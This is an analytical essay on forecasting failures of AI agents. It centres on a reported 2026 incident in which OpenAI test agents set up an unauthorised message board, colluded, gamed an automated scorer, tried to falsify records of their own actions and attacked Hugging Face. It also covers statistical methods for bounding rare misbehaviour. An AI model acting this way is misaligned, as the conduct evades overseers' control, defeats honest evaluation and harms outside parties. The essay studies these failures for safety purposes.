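Hammond and colleagues stressed that the risk factors overlap and that their list is not exhaustive. The evidence for the entries varied. Collusion had already occurred outside the laboratory. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. By contrast, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents, and they called their discussion of it speculative.

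### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated what the agents had done. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

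The test measured hacking skills and involved tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI intended to keep isolated from one another. Because of an oversight by the test's designers, some tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and many agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up an unauthorised message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

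Before the attack, most of the activity on the board served to make impossible tasks look successful to the automated scorer. The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Someone using the chess argument would have correctly identified the agents' goal, which was a passing score. The agents were also able to reach it, since within hours they had found a general way to work out the answers the test required. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers and disqualify them for cheating. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test probably made no such check, so the agents could have passed at once. Their mistaken belief about what counted as a win led them to attack another company. Someone who knew only their goal and their ability would have been more likely to predict high scores than an attack.

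The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, almost all from 7 July onwards. They had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, so some of their figures are rough. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, agreed seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published its own 37-page account on the same day.

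### What the list had named

The 2025 list by Hammond and colleagues included this general kind of failure. The usual examples of collusion are firms that should be competing, but the list expressly included agents with compatible interests that cooperate in ways people do not want. Hammond and colleagues warned that several agents might overcome safeguards that would stop each one alone, and that many agents might attack a target together. They also pointed out that developers were testing agents in isolation, and that agents trained in the same way might all fail at once.

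One of their own experiments resembled the July events more closely. They trained a small language model on documents that described how to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that the scorer was another model, but never when told that the scorer was human. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports a similar contrast in a summary with the same title as METR's report. The agents put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

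Other features of the incident were not on the list. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes five things she had wrong when the investigation began. She had expected a few agents, perhaps working separately, but there were 1,200 in contact with one another. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. She had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers, an explanation also given in The Decoder's early coverage, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and that they tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

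| Feature of the incident | On the 2025 list? |
|---|---|
| Unwanted cooperation between agents | Yes, as collusion |
| A joint attack by many agents | Yes, under multi-agent security |
| Attempts to manipulate an automated scorer | Yes, in an experiment |
| Achievements beyond a single agent | Yes, as a speculative possibility |
| Agents risking their own tasks for the group | No |
| The choice of Hugging Face and the reason for it | No |
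| The date, the number of agents and the speed of recruitment | No |

This is a moderate success for the view that only patterns can be predicted, but the list was so broad that it could hardly have failed. Fighting over computing time would have counted as conflict, and getting in one another's way as miscoordination. Hayek wanted a pattern prediction to rule something out, and this list ruled out nothing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar distinction in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, writing that people had long predicted such behaviour "in the macro" but that he, at least, had not predicted the details.

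Someone who knew the test conditions could have made a more precise forecast. Another commenter in that discussion cites the full report's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test were impossible to break into as the test required, and points out that impossible tasks are well known to make agents cheat. This would have supported a prediction of Lorenz's second kind, that more impossible tasks would lead to more cheating. OpenAI has also said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, so anyone who had studied the training records by the end of June would have had good reason to expect another board in July.

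It would have been harder to predict which board the agents would use. Cotra reports that they had set up another board five hours before the main one, but it attracted far less activity. They also communicated through two further boards and at least two places on the open internet. The number of channels suggests that contact between the agents did not depend on one lucky discovery, though agents that already knew of one channel may have created some of the others. An early lead may have decided which board became popular, as with the songs in Music Lab, but nobody can tell from only one run.

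### What a clean test can show

Suppose that researchers run a test n times and never see a certain behaviour. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates that would make the result less likely than 5 per cent are implausible, so the highest plausible rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n clean runs, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

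In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a test in which the agent did something nobody had authorised in 10 of 122 runs. That gives a best estimate of 8 per cent for the rate of such runs, with a plausible range from about 4 to 15 per cent. Even if there had been no such runs, the rate could still have been as high as 3/122, or about 2.5 per cent.

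A small test can miss misbehaviour that matters a great deal in wider use. If an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 122 runs has a 29 per cent chance of finding no misbehaviour. Over 1,000 runs, the same agent will misbehave about ten times, usually between 4 and 16, and the chance that it never misbehaves is about 1 in 23,000.

The runs also have to be representative. If the test contains no impossible tasks, for example, the bound does not apply to agents that receive such tasks. The bound also fails for a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them.

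### When the runs affect one another

Agents that can communicate do not count as independent runs. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent quickly joined it. If one agent's decision makes the others likely to follow, 1,000 agents in contact may provide only as much evidence as a single run.

The following table shows what researchers could conclude from a test in which none of 1,000 agents misbehaved, assuming that in each group either no agents misbehave or nearly all do. The bounds use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the approximation 3/n is inaccurate when n is small.

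| How the 1,000 agents ran | Independent runs | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1,000 | 0.3% of agents |
| In ten groups of 100 | 10 | 26% of groups |
| In one group | 1 | 95% of groups |

Tests on separate agents can also miss a rare agent that may be enough to change the behaviour of a whole group. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board. A test of 1,000 separate agents has a 90 per cent chance of missing this tendency. A group of 100 agents has only a 1 per cent chance of containing such an agent, but a group of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. If the agents did not influence one another, those 30,000 would produce about three cases of misbehaviour. If other agents join the board, as they did in July, there may be hundreds. Researchers therefore have to test groups of the size they intend to use, as well as individual agents.

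Agents in a group can make one another's behaviour worse, but they may also restrain one another. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that the agent that found the first way into Hugging Face later vetoed a plan to deceive people. Researchers can only find out which influence is stronger by watching agents interact.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Researchers can learn more from a test by measuring how close each run came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the probability that a given prompt will produce a given behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth.

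Suppose that researchers rank 1,000 test prompts by this probability. The tenth on the list has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the first has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Trying each prompt once would almost certainly show nothing wrong. But the number of zeros has fallen from six to four, a factor of two thirds, between the top 1 per cent of prompts and the top 0.1 per cent. The method assumes that it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold step:

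| Riskiest prompt among | Zeros | Chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues applied the transformation −ln(−ln p), which turns this pattern into a straight line, and fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities. From 900 prompts, they forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, mostly using requests for dangerous information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. If the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true probability could therefore easily be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, but the forecast is still useful to a developer who has seen no failures in testing. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but lower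 than the probability of a harmful answer in any wording.

The test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, so the forecasts were not tested against a change in what people ask. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show why this matters. If one prompt in a hundred million is of an unusually dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from real users will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to results from the ordinary prompts does not predict results from the dangerous ones. For all eleven models they tested, the method underestimated the highest probability that a reply to a toxic prompt from a real user would begin with an offensive word.

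Their remedy is to retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate, similar to how Hübler and Pines let their forecaster make its surroundings easier to predict. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the highest risks about as much as training directly against those risks did. The main experiments used a password game and a simulated grid with traps, so it is too early to say how well the remedy would work for a large commercial model.

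Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 10 in the copy, each occurrence in the copy counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer will occur about 50 times, which gives 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, its probability in the original. With 500 samples from the original, the chance of seeing it even once is about 5 per cent.

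Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about answers that consume excessive computing resources. Its estimates for 12 models varied greatly by model and by source of prompts.

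These methods are good evidence that better measurement extends forecasts. They all require researchers to name the behaviour first, so they cannot forecast a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought of. They also deal with one model at a time. For a group of agents, researchers could treat each group as one run and measure how close it came to trouble, for instance by the share of agents that answered an unauthorised message. They would need many groups and would still have to check whether the trend holds as the groups get larger.

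### Guarding, forecasting and limiting

If only patterns can be predicted, developers should guard against whole classes of behaviour, which does not require knowing the date or the details. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause, and Hammond and colleagues suggest such limits as a model for AI agents. But a precaution against the right class of behaviour can still fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another in July, and the barrier did not work. An independent second barrier, such as an automatic stop when agents start exchanging messages, would have had a better chance of stopping the contact.

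Forecasters of timing and scale would add that developers should keep watching and revise their expectations. The attack came more than two days after the first message on the main board, and a count of messages in that time would have shown activity growing. Once the attack began, hundreds of agents joined within hours, so a weekly review would have been too slow to help. Reading the evidence is also expensive, and METR estimates that its analysis of about a week's activity used $400,000 of computing.

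Longer-range forecasts of timing are much less certain. At the end of August 2026, Cotra expected that within six months AI agents would be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She based this on continued rapid growth in capabilities and on how far the July incident went beyond the cheating known six months earlier. People can at least partly check the forecast because it has a date. But one large jump between two points does not establish a rate, and agents able to set up such an operation might not do so.

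People who think the list of behaviours may be incomplete have a reason to limit deployment itself. The 2025 list did not include agents that risk their own tasks to help a group, and the next incident may involve something equally unexpected. The case for limits is stronger when a single failure would be catastrophic, because very rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. By the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million independent runs without a failure, and far more agents than that if each run involves a large group.

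Limits can stop short of a complete ban. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a developer can expect at most about three failures in the next 1,000, but as many as 3,000 in the next million. Expanding in small steps and checking for unfamiliar behaviour after each one is therefore safer. The number of interacting agents should also grow gradually, because ten trials without a failure among 100 agents do not show how 10,000 will behave. Hammond and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what restrictions on such systems should contain and where they are feasible. A model that anyone has been able to download may be impossible to withdraw.

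Restrictions can also make it harder to learn from an incident. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated the model responsible for most of the activity and blocked access even for its own researchers. This removed the danger from that model, but now nobody can rerun it under the same conditions to find out how often the agents would attack again.
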